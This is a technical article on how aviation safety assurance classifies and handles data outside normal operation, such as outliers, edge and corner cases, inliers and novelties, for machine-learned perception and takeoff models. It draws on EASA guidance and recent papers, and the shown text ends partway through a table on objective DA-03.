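# Data outside normal operation in the safety assurance of machine-learned perception

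## Operating domains and nominal data

Data outside normal operation is any input that differs from the ordinary, correct data that developers mainly design a system for. A machine-learned perception system turns camera images or other sensor readings into a description of its surroundings, such as where the runway lies or whether a pedestrian is stepping into the lane. A regulator or manufacturer approves the system for a stated range of conditions. In service, it also receives inputs that are rare, extreme, corrupted, outside that range, or of a kind nobody foresaw.

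Safety standards sort these inputs into categories, including outliers, edge cases, corner cases, singular points, inliers and novelties. An input's category determines how a system must handle it. Aviation and road-vehicle engineers use some of the same terms for different things, and even two aviation documents may define "edge case" differently. Developers also need a way to decide when they have collected enough data, which is difficult for inputs that rarely occur.

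### How a perception model learns

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. In a runway detector, the input is an image and the output is a box around the runway with a confidence score. Developers collect images and mark the runway in each one, rather than writing rules for what a runway looks like. During training, the model draws a box on an image, a cost function measures how far that box is from the marked one, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model usually draws good boxes on new images too, provided they resemble the training images.

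Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They use the test set to measure how well the finished model performs, so it has to be independent of the other two. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counts two data sets as independent when they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence. Splitting two photographs of one runway, taken a second apart, between the training and test sets would make the second condition hard to meet, because a model could do well on the test photograph by having memorised the other. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 synthetic runway images, therefore splits its data by airport, with about half of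 the airports for training and the rest for testing.

Even a clean test set gives little information about rare inputs if developers look only at the average. Suppose that a test set holds 10,000 images, and that in 20 of them the sun shines straight into the lens. If a share *p* of the images shows the rare condition, the overall score is

(1 − *p*) × (score on common images) + *p* × (score on rare images).

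Here *p* is 0.002. A detector that finds the runway in 99% of the common images and in none of the 20 rare ones scores 98.8% overall, compared with 99% for a detector that does equally well on both. The difference is easy to overlook, even though the first detector misses the runway whenever the aircraft flies into the sun. For rarer conditions, the test set may have no examples. If a condition turns up once in 100,000 independent images, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

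A second weakness is that a test set from the same source as the training set cannot show how the model behaves on other sources. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same landing approaches with five image generators, some based on satellite photographs and some on flight simulators. A detector they trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane test images but poorly on images from all the other generators.

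### Safety assurance

Safety assurance is a planned process for producing evidence that developers have found and corrected errors, with more effort where an error could do more harm. Aviation engineers have long done this for ordinary software and call it development assurance. They write requirements, trace the design and code back to them, and test each requirement. The worst consequence of a failure sets the assurance level, which determines how much of this work they must do.

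That method fits learned components badly. A runway detector's behaviour comes from examples, and no engineer can point to the weight that implements a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) traces the shortcomings of the existing standards to this shift from requirements to data. EASA's remedy is "learning assurance", which adds evidence about the data, the training and the trained model's behaviour on unseen inputs. The agency is cautious about how much this evidence can show. In the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), it plans at first to exclude applications in which any part of a learned component is at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft.

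The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper for comment (EASA, 2026). Werner and colleagues expected an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to appear in 2026.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

EASA defines the operational domain (OD) as the set of conditions under which the whole system is meant to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the equivalent set for a learned component inside that system, which EASA calls an "AI/ML constituent". This component consists of one or more trained models and the data processing around them. In a runway detector, that processing might resize the image before the model receives it and discard low-confidence bounding boxes afterwards. Werner and colleagues point out that road-vehicle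 standards instead use "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole driving system.

Engineers derive the ODD from the OD much as they derive requirements for an aircraft's parts from those for the whole aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups the parameters under three headings: the environment (weather, brightness), the operation of the aircraft (altitude, pitch, roll) and the health of the system (such as whether it must cope with a failed sensor). The ODD is more detailed than the OD, since a camera adds parameters such as contrast and blur from vibration. It is also often narrower. For example, a landing system may have to work at night while its learned component works only by day, so another part of the system must cover night landings. In exceptional cases,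 EASA allows a parameter to have a wider range in the ODD than in the OD, when the extra data improves the model.

A simple detector with four parameters and invented values shows what an ODD contains.

| Parameter | Range | Distribution in operation | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 2 km or more | 10 km or more on most approaches | None |
| Sun angle above the horizon | 5° to 90° | Below 10° on one approach in 50 | None |
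| Distance to the runway | 280 m to 6 km | Roughly even during an approach | Never greater than the visibility |
| Runway slope | −2% to +2% | Steeper than 1.5% on one approach in 100 | None |

The ranges set the outer limits. The distributions describe how often each value occurs within those limits, which developers need to know to judge their data. The dependency excludes combinations that the ranges alone would allow. With 3 km of visibility, for example, the detector has to find a runway 2 km away but is not required to find one at 5 km.

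In real ODDs, too, the limits on one parameter can depend on another. Bougacha and colleagues limit their approaches to between 6,000 m and 280 m before the runway threshold and to within 3° either side of the centreline. The permitted roll, the sideways tilt of the aircraft, depends on the distance: up to 30° beyond 4,500 m, up to 15° from there to 2,500 m, and up to 10° closer in. A roll of 20° is inside the ODD at 5,000 m but outside it at 1,000 m. Software that checked roll and distance separately would accept both cases.

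### Nominal data and the other categories

Nominal data is correct data inside the ODD that belongs to none of the special categories. For the four-parameter detector, an accurately recorded image from 3 km out, in clear air, with the sun at 40° and a nearly level runway, is nominal. The other categories each depart from this in their own way:

- An outlier lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, like an approach in fog with 500 m of visibility.
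- An edge case is unusual in one parameter, which means at the limit of its range in one definition and rarely seen in another; a sun 5° above the horizon on an otherwise ordinary approach is both.
- A corner case is unusual in two or more parameters at once, such as the same low sun over a runway with a 2% slope.
- An infeasible corner case combines extreme values in a way that is no part of the intended function and so lies outside the ODD, for example a runway 6 km away in 2 km of visibility.
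- An inlier is wrong data that looks valid because an error moved it inside the ODD, such as an image from 5 nautical miles out (about 9.3 km) that someone filed as 5 km.
- A singular point is a point where a mathematical object is undefined or stops being well behaved, as the sun's compass bearing is when the sun stands directly overhead.
- A novelty is inside the ODD as written but would be outside it had developers included a missing parameter: a runway under snow on a clear day, if the detector was never meant for snow and no parameter describes the surface.

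Out-of-distribution (OOD) data needs separate treatment because it is defined relative to the training data, not the ODD. If every training image shows green countryside, an image of a desert runway is out of distribution even when all four parameters have ordinary values. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish ODD membership and resemblance to the training data from whether the particular model can handle the input. A model may succeed on an unfamiliar image, and it may produce an incorrect box even when the image is within the ODD or resembles the training data.

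### Completeness and representativeness

EASA requires developers to show that their data sets are complete and representative. A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD to the degree that the data requirements specify, and representative if the distribution of its key characteristics resembles that of real operation. A data set can have one property without the other. Bougacha and colleagues drew positions and angles evenly across the permitted ranges, ten per distance segment for each runway, so that in the farthest segment a roll near 30° is as common as level flight. Such sampling covers the ranges well but does not reflect how airliners fly. A recording of ordinary airline approaches would be representative but incomplete, with thousands of nearly identical descents and hardly any data near the limits.

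Corner cases are the hardest data to collect by representative sampling. In the invented ODD above, the sun is below 10° on one approach in 50, and the runway is steeper than 1.5% on one in 100. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide on one approach in 5,000, so a developer who wants 100 such approaches would have to record about half a million. Developers therefore use simulation or deliberately seek out rare combinations.

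Both properties are relative to the ODD as written. The ODD of *LARD 2.0* includes only good weather, so a data set could cover it perfectly and contain no fog. The finished data set can also cover less than planned. The sampling plan called for roughly 30,000 images per generator, but quality checks left between 18,000 and 26,000, partly because some camera positions were inside hillsides. Airports in mountainous country have presumably lost more images than others, which would not be visible from the total count. To make such gaps checkable, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, translate the limits of a landing system into properties of individual images. They then use these properties to derive data requirements that developers can verify.

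### Why normal conditions are not enough

Aviation rules do not permit assuring a system for nominal data alone, although that would be simpler. EASA bases its definition of the OD on existing guidance for large aeroplanes, under which the foreseeable conditions include "normal, non-normal, and emergency conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. The adverse ones include singular points, edge and corner cases, and OOD data. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

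In practice, an operator cannot choose every input. An airline can refuse to send an aircraft to an airport in fog, but it cannot stop fog from forming during the flight or an insect from hitting the camera lens on the approach. Operators have even less choice in an emergency. A crew with a failing engine may have to land on the nearest runway even if its slope is outside the operational design domain (ODD), at a time when they have little attention to spare.

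Inside the ODD, safe behaviour means a correct answer. Kaakai and colleagues extend this requirement to edge cases and to corner cases that belong to the intended function, where the model must meet its requirements as it does on nominal data. Outliers should not reach the model at all, so the system around it must detect the problem and either block the input or switch to another function. For example, a landing system in thick fog may stay safe without giving a correct answer if it removes the box from the display and tells the crew that visual guidance is unavailable. The crew then continues on other instruments or breaks off the approach.

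A model will not reliably stop detecting objects at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find only runways inside their ODD, but it also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways in a band just beyond the limits, though the boxes it drew there may well have been accurate. A second detector, trained on the outer band as well, found 7,808. Its precision score on the original ODD was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the first, because the scoring treated boxes around the outer runways as false alarms. If a system must withhold answers beyond a boundary, its designers need a separate mechanism, such as a run-time monitor that checks inputs and outputs.

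Whether withholding an answer is safe depends on the rest of the system and on when it happens. At 70 metres per second, a typical approach speed for an airliner, a crew that loses the box 6 km out has about 86 seconds before the threshold, while a crew that loses it at 280 m has four. Inliers and novelties are even harder to handle, because the values that reach the component look valid and so provide no basis for withholding an answer. Kaakai and colleagues propose comparing independent inputs to catch inliers. For novelties, they rely mainly on a thorough search for missing parameters during development, because engineers who could detect the relevant feature in flight would already have included it in the ODD.

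## A takeoff model: categories set by the domain's boundary

An input can be unusual because of where it lies or how rarely it occurs. Kaakai and colleagues base most of their categories on whether a data point is inside the operational design domain (ODD), outside it or exactly on its boundary. They wrote as members of a joint committee on AI in aviation run by two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, and intended the categories as reference terms for the committee's planned standard. Their worked example, a learned component used during takeoff, has only two parameters, speed and altitude, so every input is a point on a two-dimensional chart.

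### From the flight envelope to the model

The chart shows a flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly. Speed is given as a Mach number, the true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. The full envelope, covering every phase of flight, is the aircraft's operational domain. Engineers assign the takeoff part to a subsystem and then to a learned component, whose ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it.

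The component contains a trained model with a smaller ODD of its own. In the example, developers have too little takeoff data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above. The component must still handle a takeoff from an airfield at −1,000 ft, so it needs another function there, perhaps a conventional table of values. Cappi and colleagues similarly limited their runway detector to images with a single runway to land on. They point out that developers must report such a restriction to the designers of the whole system, who may need to change the architecture or the operating conditions.

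Kaakai and colleagues draw the ODD as a five-sided shape, the rectangle formed by the two ranges with one corner cut off. The missing corner is Mach 0 at 15,000 ft. An aircraft could be there only if it stood on a runway at that height, and no such runway exists. The corner at Mach 0.4 and 15,000 ft stays in, since an aircraft can climb through that altitude after taking off from lower ground.

A real takeoff model has a similar structure. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, follow the committee's standard, which they still describe as "on-going". Their model estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, recorded over 25 time steps during takeoff. Rules check whether the inputs are in the ODD, and the component marks its estimate as invalid if they are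 not. Valot and colleagues give two reasons for making the ODD narrower than the range of the incoming signals: the data may be too thin in some areas, or the model may perform badly there. If performance sets the boundary, retraining the model can move it, so an input near the boundary may change category even though the flight is the same.

### Placing the points

Kaakai and colleagues plot points on the chart, and several belong to one category for the model and a different one for the component.

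| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| 0.35, 2,000 ft (true altitude 20,000 ft) | Inlier | Inlier |
| 0.3, 14,000 ft (in warm air) | Novelty | Novelty |

At (0.1, 0 ft), an aircraft is rolling along a sea-level runway. Its altitude is at the model's lower limit and its speed is not at a limit, so the point is an edge case for the model. The same point is nominal for the component, whose domain extends 1,300 ft lower. At (0, 0 ft), the aircraft is standing still. Both values are at the model's lower limits, but only the speed is at a limit for the component.

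The point (0.4, −1,300 ft) matters most in practice. It is too low for the model, which must never receive it. The component must still handle it correctly, because it combines the component's highest permitted speed with its lowest permitted altitude and is therefore part of the intended function. A requirement to "reject outliers" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means outliers for the model or for the component.

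Kaakai and colleagues also class the infeasible corner case at (0, 15,000 ft) as an outlier. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) later made removing impossible combinations a formal step in preparing tests, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

The inlier began as an outlier at (0.35, 20,000 ft), far above any takeoff. A scaling error during data preparation divided its altitude by ten, moving it to 2,000 ft, where it looks ordinary. According to Kaakai and colleagues, the model may then produce a control value suited to 20,000 ft while the aircraft is at 2,000 ft. A mislabelled training record would have this effect because it pairs the low altitude with the control value for the high one. If the same scaling error occurred in service, an aircraft at 20,000 ft would instead get a response meant for takeoff.

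The point (0.3, 14,000 ft) is novel because the parameters do not include air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model responds as it would to the nominal point (0.225, 14,000 ft), which is wrong for the actual conditions. The numbers are only schematic, since air at 14,000 ft is normally about −13 °C and would have to reach roughly 190 °C to lower the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225 at constant airspeed. With air 30 °C warmer than normal, the Mach number would fall to about 0.284, so a realistic error would be smaller and easier to miss.

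### When heavier aircraft leave the domain

Cargo aircraft with a high maximum takeoff weight often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers intended the component only for other aircraft, a value of Mach 0.45 is an outlier and the operator is using the product outside its purpose. If they intended it for cargo aircraft too, a requirement is missing and the domain is too small. Kaakai and colleagues define a second, "as-operated" domain for the latter case, with an upper limit of Mach 0.5.

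Widening the domain also changes the category of points already inside it. The old corner case at (0.4, −1,300 ft) becomes an edge case because 0.4 is no longer the highest speed. The new corner is at (0.5, −1,300 ft). Points along the old speed limit, such as (0.4, 5,000 ft), become nominal. Developers who had tested the old corner thoroughly would have no evidence about the new one.

The component receives Mach 0.45 either way, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and people who know the product's intended use have to decide which is right. Kaakai and colleagues therefore require developers to analyse outliers found in service and, where necessary, revise the ODD. The cause may be a mistake in the requirements, a deficiency in data collection or a lack of knowledge. A monitor that discards outliers without recording them loses any evidence that the domain is wrong.

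Instead of raising the speed limit for every aircraft, developers could add takeoff weight as a parameter and let the limit depend on it. Mach 0.45 would then be normal for a heavy aircraft and an outlier for a light one. This works only if the weight can be determined on board. Valot and colleagues note that helicopters have no weight sensor. Current practice is to add up conservative figures for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A parameter can therefore belong in the ODD and still be hard to check in flight.

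### In-sample and out-of-sample data

Kaakai and colleagues also divide data by whether developers used it in learning. The model will have to process both in-sample and out-of-sample data in operation, but developers used only the in-sample data in learning. Their chart counts both training and test data as in-sample and reserves "out-of-sample" for data that arrives in service. Many statisticians would call a test set out-of-sample, because nobody fitted the weights to it. The chart's stricter usage has some merit, since developers who reject a model after a poor test result have let the test data influence which model they deploy.

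Data in each category can be in-sample or out-of-sample. An edge case from a recorded flight in the training set is in-sample, and an edge case on next week's flight is out-of-sample. Developers can measure performance on in-sample data directly, but for out-of-sample data they depend on generalisation, the model's ability to do well on data it has not seen.

Valot and colleagues also define out-of-sample data as data seen in neither training nor testing. For the helicopter model, they require the average error on the test set to stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. The test set must also be large enough that, with at least 99% probability, the average error over the whole ODD population is within 5% of the test-set average. An average error of 3% on the test set would then mean at most 3.15% in operation. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 1,500 independent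 takeoffs would be enough for the test set.

That calculation assumes the test flights resemble the flights in service. Because the requirement concerns an average, a model can meet it and still fail on rare combinations. Developers therefore have to test edge and corner cases separately.

### Effects and mitigations

For each combination of category and location, Kaakai and colleagues list what could go wrong and what engineers could do about it. They present the lists as examples and do not claim that they are complete. Simplified, they come to this:

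| Data | Possible effect | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, in-sample | Poor performance on particular known inputs | Recognise those inputs; replace the value or switch to a backup |
| Nominal, out-of-sample | Poor performance in parts of the domain | Watch for drift in the data; send inputs from weak regions to another function |
| Edge and feasible corner cases | Malfunction of the model | Monitor extreme values; keep the aircraft within its limits and switch to a backup |
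| Outliers | Malfunction of the model or component | Filter the input; reroute it to another function; analyse it later |
| Inliers | Incorrect response | Compare independent inputs |
| Novelties | Incorrect response | Search more thoroughly for parameters; monitor the range of outputs |

For edge cases and feasible corner cases, the system needs a backup in case the model fails to give the correct output. Kaakai and colleagues treat the two categories together in this part of the analysis, but they expect the effects to differ in particular applications, so a real project would have to analyse each separately.

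For outliers, the right response depends on which boundary the input has crossed. Suppose an aircraft takes off from an airfield at −1,000 ft. The altitude is outside the model's domain but inside the component's, so the component must accept the input, keep it away from the model and use its other function. As the aircraft climbs through sea level, the model takes over, and the first input it receives is an edge case. If the two functions give different outputs at that point, the component's output jumps during takeoff, which is a good reason to test the boundary closely. At Mach 0.45, the aircraft is outside both domains, so the surrounding subsystem has to catch the input and route it to something else, possibly something without machine learning.

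Developers must also keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training data. For outliers, this mostly means checking records against the ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public runway dataset were inside their own ODD, and they trained on those alone. This check cannot find inliers or novelties, because both pass it.

Cross-checking can expose an inlier in service if the inputs are independent. Two altitude sources that report 20,000 ft and 2,000 ft cannot both be right, and the component can withhold its output until another source shows which is correct. The comparison fails if the scaling error is in software that processes both sources, since both will then report 2,000 ft. Cross-checking also cannot detect the effect of a wrong record in the training set, because the altitude in flight is correct and the model has learned the wrong response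 to it.

### Can a system detect a novelty?

Kaakai and colleagues doubt that operational monitoring can detect novelties, because developers would already have made any detectable feature an ODD parameter. They add that the data would then be nominal, which fits poorly with their definition of a novelty as data that a correctly described ODD would have excluded. Adding a parameter could make the data either nominal or outliers. With temperature as a parameter, for example, warm air would be nominal if the developers extended the model to cover it and an outlier otherwise.

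The argument assumes that developers include whatever they can detect. Air temperature fits this assumption poorly, because aircraft routinely measure it. The developers in the example had the sensors but did not realise that temperature mattered. The argument shows only that a monitor limited to the listed parameters cannot catch a departure in an unlisted one.

Other monitors compare an input with the training data without identifying what has changed. Dario and colleagues reserve a category for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and a novelty could fall into it. A monitor can detect the missing factor only if it leaves a trace in the input. Snow on a runway alters much of a camera image, but warm air leaves no trace in the takeoff example because the component receives two numbers and both look ordinary.

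Kaakai and colleagues offer a partial answer: monitor the output. If a novelty leads the model to produce a value outside the permitted range, the system can block or replace that value, or switch to a backup, without knowing the cause. But this would probably miss the novelty they describe, because the model responds to it as it would to a nominal point, and that response is within the permitted range. In general, output monitoring misses novelties that lead the model to produce a plausible value.

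Clamping a model's output, a common design choice, can weaken this protection further. The last layer of the helicopter model is a clamp, which replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit, so the estimated weight can never exceed the maximum takeoff weight. That protects the systems that use the estimate, but a range check after the clamp would never raise an alarm, even for an overloaded helicopter. Engineers would have to check the value before the clamp or count how often the estimate equals the limit.

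That leaves the search for parameters during development. For this, Werner and colleagues have proposed a tabular language and a step-by-step process for describing the operational domain and the ODD. Their method produced a more detailed ODD for a collision-avoidance system than others had defined. More detail makes an omission less likely but cannot guarantee that the ODD is complete.

### Do the categories overlap?

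Kaakai and colleagues say their categories are disjoint, meaning that a data point belongs to only one of them relative to a given domain. But their formal definitions overlap. An edge case has exactly one parameter at an extreme value and a corner case has "at least one", so every edge case is also a corner case. This includes (0.1, 0 ft), which the paper lists only as an edge case. The later explanation of infeasible corner cases uses "two or more" extreme parameters instead. This wording is clearly better, and it matches how the paper classifies its points.

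Even the corrected wording fits the rest of the definition only when there are two parameters. The paper places feasible corner cases at the vertices of the ODD, the points where its sides meet. In a rectangle, a point with two extreme values is a vertex. If the developers add temperature as a third parameter, the domain becomes a box, and a takeoff at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft in mild air has two extreme values but lies partway along an edge. It is a corner case if two extreme values are enough, but not if the point must be a vertex. Counting extreme values is more useful because it also includes unusual pairs in a domain with many parameters.

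The missing corner in the takeoff domain creates another gap. Suppose the slanted side that replaces it runs between the invented coordinates (0, 10,000 ft) and (0.15, 15,000 ft). The point halfway along, (0.075, 12,500 ft), is on the boundary, but neither value is the highest or lowest in its range. The point is therefore not an edge case or a corner case, and it is not an outlier either. One could call a speed extreme if it is the lowest permitted at that altitude, but by the same rule the altitude would be extreme too, as the highest permitted at that speed, and every point on the slanted side would be a corner case.

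A boundary has no thickness, so an aircraft will almost never be at exactly Mach 0.4. Engineers need a tolerance, and the definitions do not provide one. Suppose they count the outer 5% at each end of a range as extreme, and that the values are independent and evenly spread. With two parameters, 81% of inputs are nominal, 18% are edge cases and 1% are corner cases. With 14 parameters, as in the helicopter model, 22.9% are nominal, 35.6% are edge cases and 41.5% are corner cases, which makes the category meant for unusual combinations the largest. Real flight data is neither independent nor evenly spread, but corner cases still become more common as more parameters have some chance of being extreme.

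Inputs at the boundary can be common in a small domain too. Every takeoff includes an edge case because it begins at Mach 0, the lower speed limit, and a takeoff from a sea-level runway starts at a corner case of the model's domain. Under a definition based on rarity, such as those in European aviation guidance and in the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), an aircraft standing on the runway would be ordinary. Conversely, a rare combination of inputs can be well inside the ranges, and a test plan based only on boundaries would not specifically target it.

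Inliers and novelties overlap with other categories for a different reason. A point's coordinates are enough to decide whether it is inside the domain, on its boundary or outside, but not whether the altitude is correct or the air is warm. The point (0.35, 2,000 ft) is nominal if the aircraft is really there and an inlier if the aircraft is actually at 20,000 ft. A takeoff in warm air from a sea-level runway could be both an edge case and a novelty. The categories become disjoint only if engineers also fix an order of precedence, for instance by asking first whether the data is wrong, then whether a parameter is missing, and then where the point lies. Engineers can follow that order when they investigate an incident, but a monitor in flight usually cannot, because it has only the coordinates.

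### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would benefit from formalisation, which could show whether the categories cover an ODD. Later work has formalised the domain more than the categories. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD as a parameter space together with the conditions that a point in it must satisfy. The paper derives those conditions from recorded operational data, whereas engineers normally write them by hand.

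In their method, every distinct recorded condition *i* gives each point *x* a local score α*ᵢ*(*x*), which is 1 at the recorded condition itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine into an overall affinity:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)).

A point that gets a score of 0.5 from each of two records, and almost nothing from the others, has an affinity of 0.75. A point is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some valid records and choose how often they are willing to exclude a valid condition by mistake. They can also supply examples of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, and the method reduces the influence of nearby records until it excludes all of these examples.

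Christensen and colleagues tried this on data from two collision-avoidance systems whose real domains they knew. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of valid conditions like those recorded, and more than 99% of the test points that the derived domains accepted were inside the known ones. However, the derived domains were much too small. They included 59% of the test points in one system's known domain and 46% in the other's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of those domains. An ODD derived this way is conservative and would reject many inputs that the component is supposed to handle.

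The method handles holes and missing corners in the data well. In one test, Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the data and checked whether the derived domain excluded it. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the held-out points from the cut region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they supplied points from the region as counterexamples. For takeoffs, the method should exclude Mach 0 at 15,000 ft without anyone having to think of that case, because no aircraft has ever been recorded there.

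Affinity fades gradually, and the boundary is no longer a line where a parameter reaches its limit. Christensen and colleagues suggest using this gradual decline to give graded warnings before a system leaves its domain. An edge case might correspond to an affinity just above the threshold. A corner case has no obvious counterpart, because affinity is a single number and does not show how many parameters are unusual.

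Errors and gaps in the recorded data also carry over to the domain. It includes unsafe conditions that crews happened to fly in and omits valid conditions that nobody recorded. If the records come only from passenger aircraft, cargo takeoffs at Mach 0.45 may still fall outside the domain, as they did when engineers wrote the limits by hand. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how the method behaves when records are mislabeled. The method also cannot account for a parameter that nobody recorded. If the data contains speed and altitude but not temperature, a takeoff in unusually warm air gets the same affinity as one in cold air at the same Mach number and altitude.

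## European aviation guidance: categories set by rarity

Flight recordings show which values occur and how often. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases two of its categories on that frequency. In the second issue of its Concept Paper (2024), EASA defines an edge case as a situation that is rare for one parameter of the operational design domain (ODD), meaning that the value has a low share in that parameter's distribution. A corner case is rare in this sense for at least two parameters. An outlier is outside the range of at least one parameter, however often it occurs.

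EASA's numbered objectives set out the work that the applicant, the company seeking approval, is expected to do for these categories. The Concept Paper is not law, and EASA describes the objectives as a first usable set, not as definitive guidance. But EASA can apply them to a project through a certification review item, a document that settles how an applicant will deal with an unusual design.

### What EASA excludes from nominal data

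EASA counts a data point as nominal if it is inside the ODD and is not an inlier, a singular point, an edge case or a corner case. Outliers and infeasible corner cases are not nominal either, because they are outside the ODD.

This list omits novelties, so the takeoff in unusually warm air counts as nominal until somebody notices the missing parameter. EASA then expects developers to analyse the data and perhaps extend the ODD. The list also omits out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

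EASA's definition of an inlier is narrower than the one in the takeoff example. It covers only data that ended up inside the ODD through an error in data management, such as a Fahrenheit temperature labelled as Celsius. A reading of 30 °F, just below freezing, would be treated as a warm 30 °C and pass any range check. If a sensor made the same mistake in flight, the value would be just as misleading, but EASA would not class it as an inlier.

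### Rarity and boundaries compared

Mach 0 is an edge case under Kaakai and colleagues' boundary-based definition but not under EASA's rarity-based one, because every takeoff includes it. A rare value in the middle of a range is an edge case only under EASA's definition.

Suppose that an airline starts 95% of its takeoffs near sea level and almost all the others from an airport at 13,000 ft. One takeoff in 1,000 starts from an airfield at 7,500 ft. Few takeoffs reach Mach 0.4, and hardly any start below sea level. The two definitions then classify four points as follows:

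| Mach number and altitude | By boundary | By rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 500 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.2, 7,500 ft | Nominal | Edge case |
| 0.4, −1,300 ft | Corner case | Corner case |
| 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Outside the ODD, but not a corner case |

This airline's aircraft never stand still at 15,000 ft, but the last row is not a corner case because Mach 0 is common on its own. This is a side effect of EASA's wording, which requires a corner case to be rare in each of its parameters separately.

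Common values can also combine into a rare situation. Suppose mist and a strong crosswind each occur on one approach in ten but coincide on only one in 10,000, because mist usually forms in calm air. If both values are well within their ranges, the combination is not a corner case under either definition, so a developer who follows only these definitions has no reason to look for it.

EASA does not specify how rare a value must be, and a value's rarity depends on what developers count. Every takeoff includes Mach 0, but a recorder that stores one row per second during a 40-second takeoff may store only one row at Mach 0. The value then occurs in 100% of takeoffs but 2.5% of rows, so a developer with a 5% threshold would classify it as rare when counting rows but not when counting takeoffs.

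Almost no two records have exactly the same speed, so developers also have to group the values of a continuous parameter into bands and choose the band width. If the values are spread evenly over the parameter's range, each of 10 equal bands holds 10% of the data, and each of 100 holds 1%. With a threshold of 2%, using 10 bands produces no edge cases, while using 100 makes every value an edge case. Developers therefore need to state the unit, band width and threshold in a rarity-based test plan, just as they need to state a tolerance in a boundary-based one.

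### Effects on data collection

Developers who define edge cases by boundaries can plan their data as soon as they know the limits. A rectangular domain with two parameters has four corners, and one with 14 parameters, like that of the helicopter weight model, has 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Developers can calculate the coordinates of each corner and simulate the ones that no aircraft has flown. EASA prefers real data for testing but accepts synthetic data as a supplement, and gives the example of data at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope.

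A rarity-based plan requires a reliable estimate of how often each value occurs. EASA names the lack of reliable information about distributions as one of the main difficulties in judging whether a data set is complete. The estimates are least reliable for rare values, which matter most here. If a condition appears on four of 10,000 recorded flights, its true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 in 10,000 (a 95% confidence interval). Developers who set their threshold at 5 in 10,000 could not tell from these recordings whether the condition is an edge case.

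Rarity can also change after approval. If the airline starts daily flights from the airfield at 7,500 ft, takeoffs there stop being edge cases, although neither the ODD nor the model has changed. A developer would have to keep comparing recorded operations with the original distribution, which EASA already recommends for detecting drift.

The two definitions cover different causes of error, so developers who want to cover both risks need both lists. A rare value is risky because the model has had few examples to learn from. A value at the boundary is risky because the training data may lie on only one side of it, and a little sensor noise can push the input out of the domain. The training data has many examples at Mach 0 but none at lower speeds, and few at 7,500 ft but many at higher and lower altitudes.

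Collecting extra examples of rare values makes the data set less representative of real operation. EASA lists stratified sampling among the possible sampling methods, and it offers a way around this. Developers divide the data into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by how often each group occurs. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 ordinary takeoffs and 1,000 of a kind that makes up 1% of operations, and that the model's average error is 2% on the first group and 6% on the second. The plain average is 4%, but the expected error in operation is

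0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 6% = 2.04%.

The developers can report 2.04% for the whole domain and 6% for the rare group. A random sample of the same size would contain about 20 rare takeoffs, too few for a precise estimate.

### Defining the domain: objective DA-03

Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them to those of the whole system's operational domain where they correspond. The categories appear in the "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's description of how an applicant could meet the objective. During the repeated rounds of learning, applicants should pay particular attention to each category, and the action differs:

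| Category | Action during ODD definition | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal data | Define | Test stability (LM-12) |
| Edge and corner cases | Identify | Test stability (LM-12) and robustness (LM-13) |
| Infeasible corner cases | Define | None specified |
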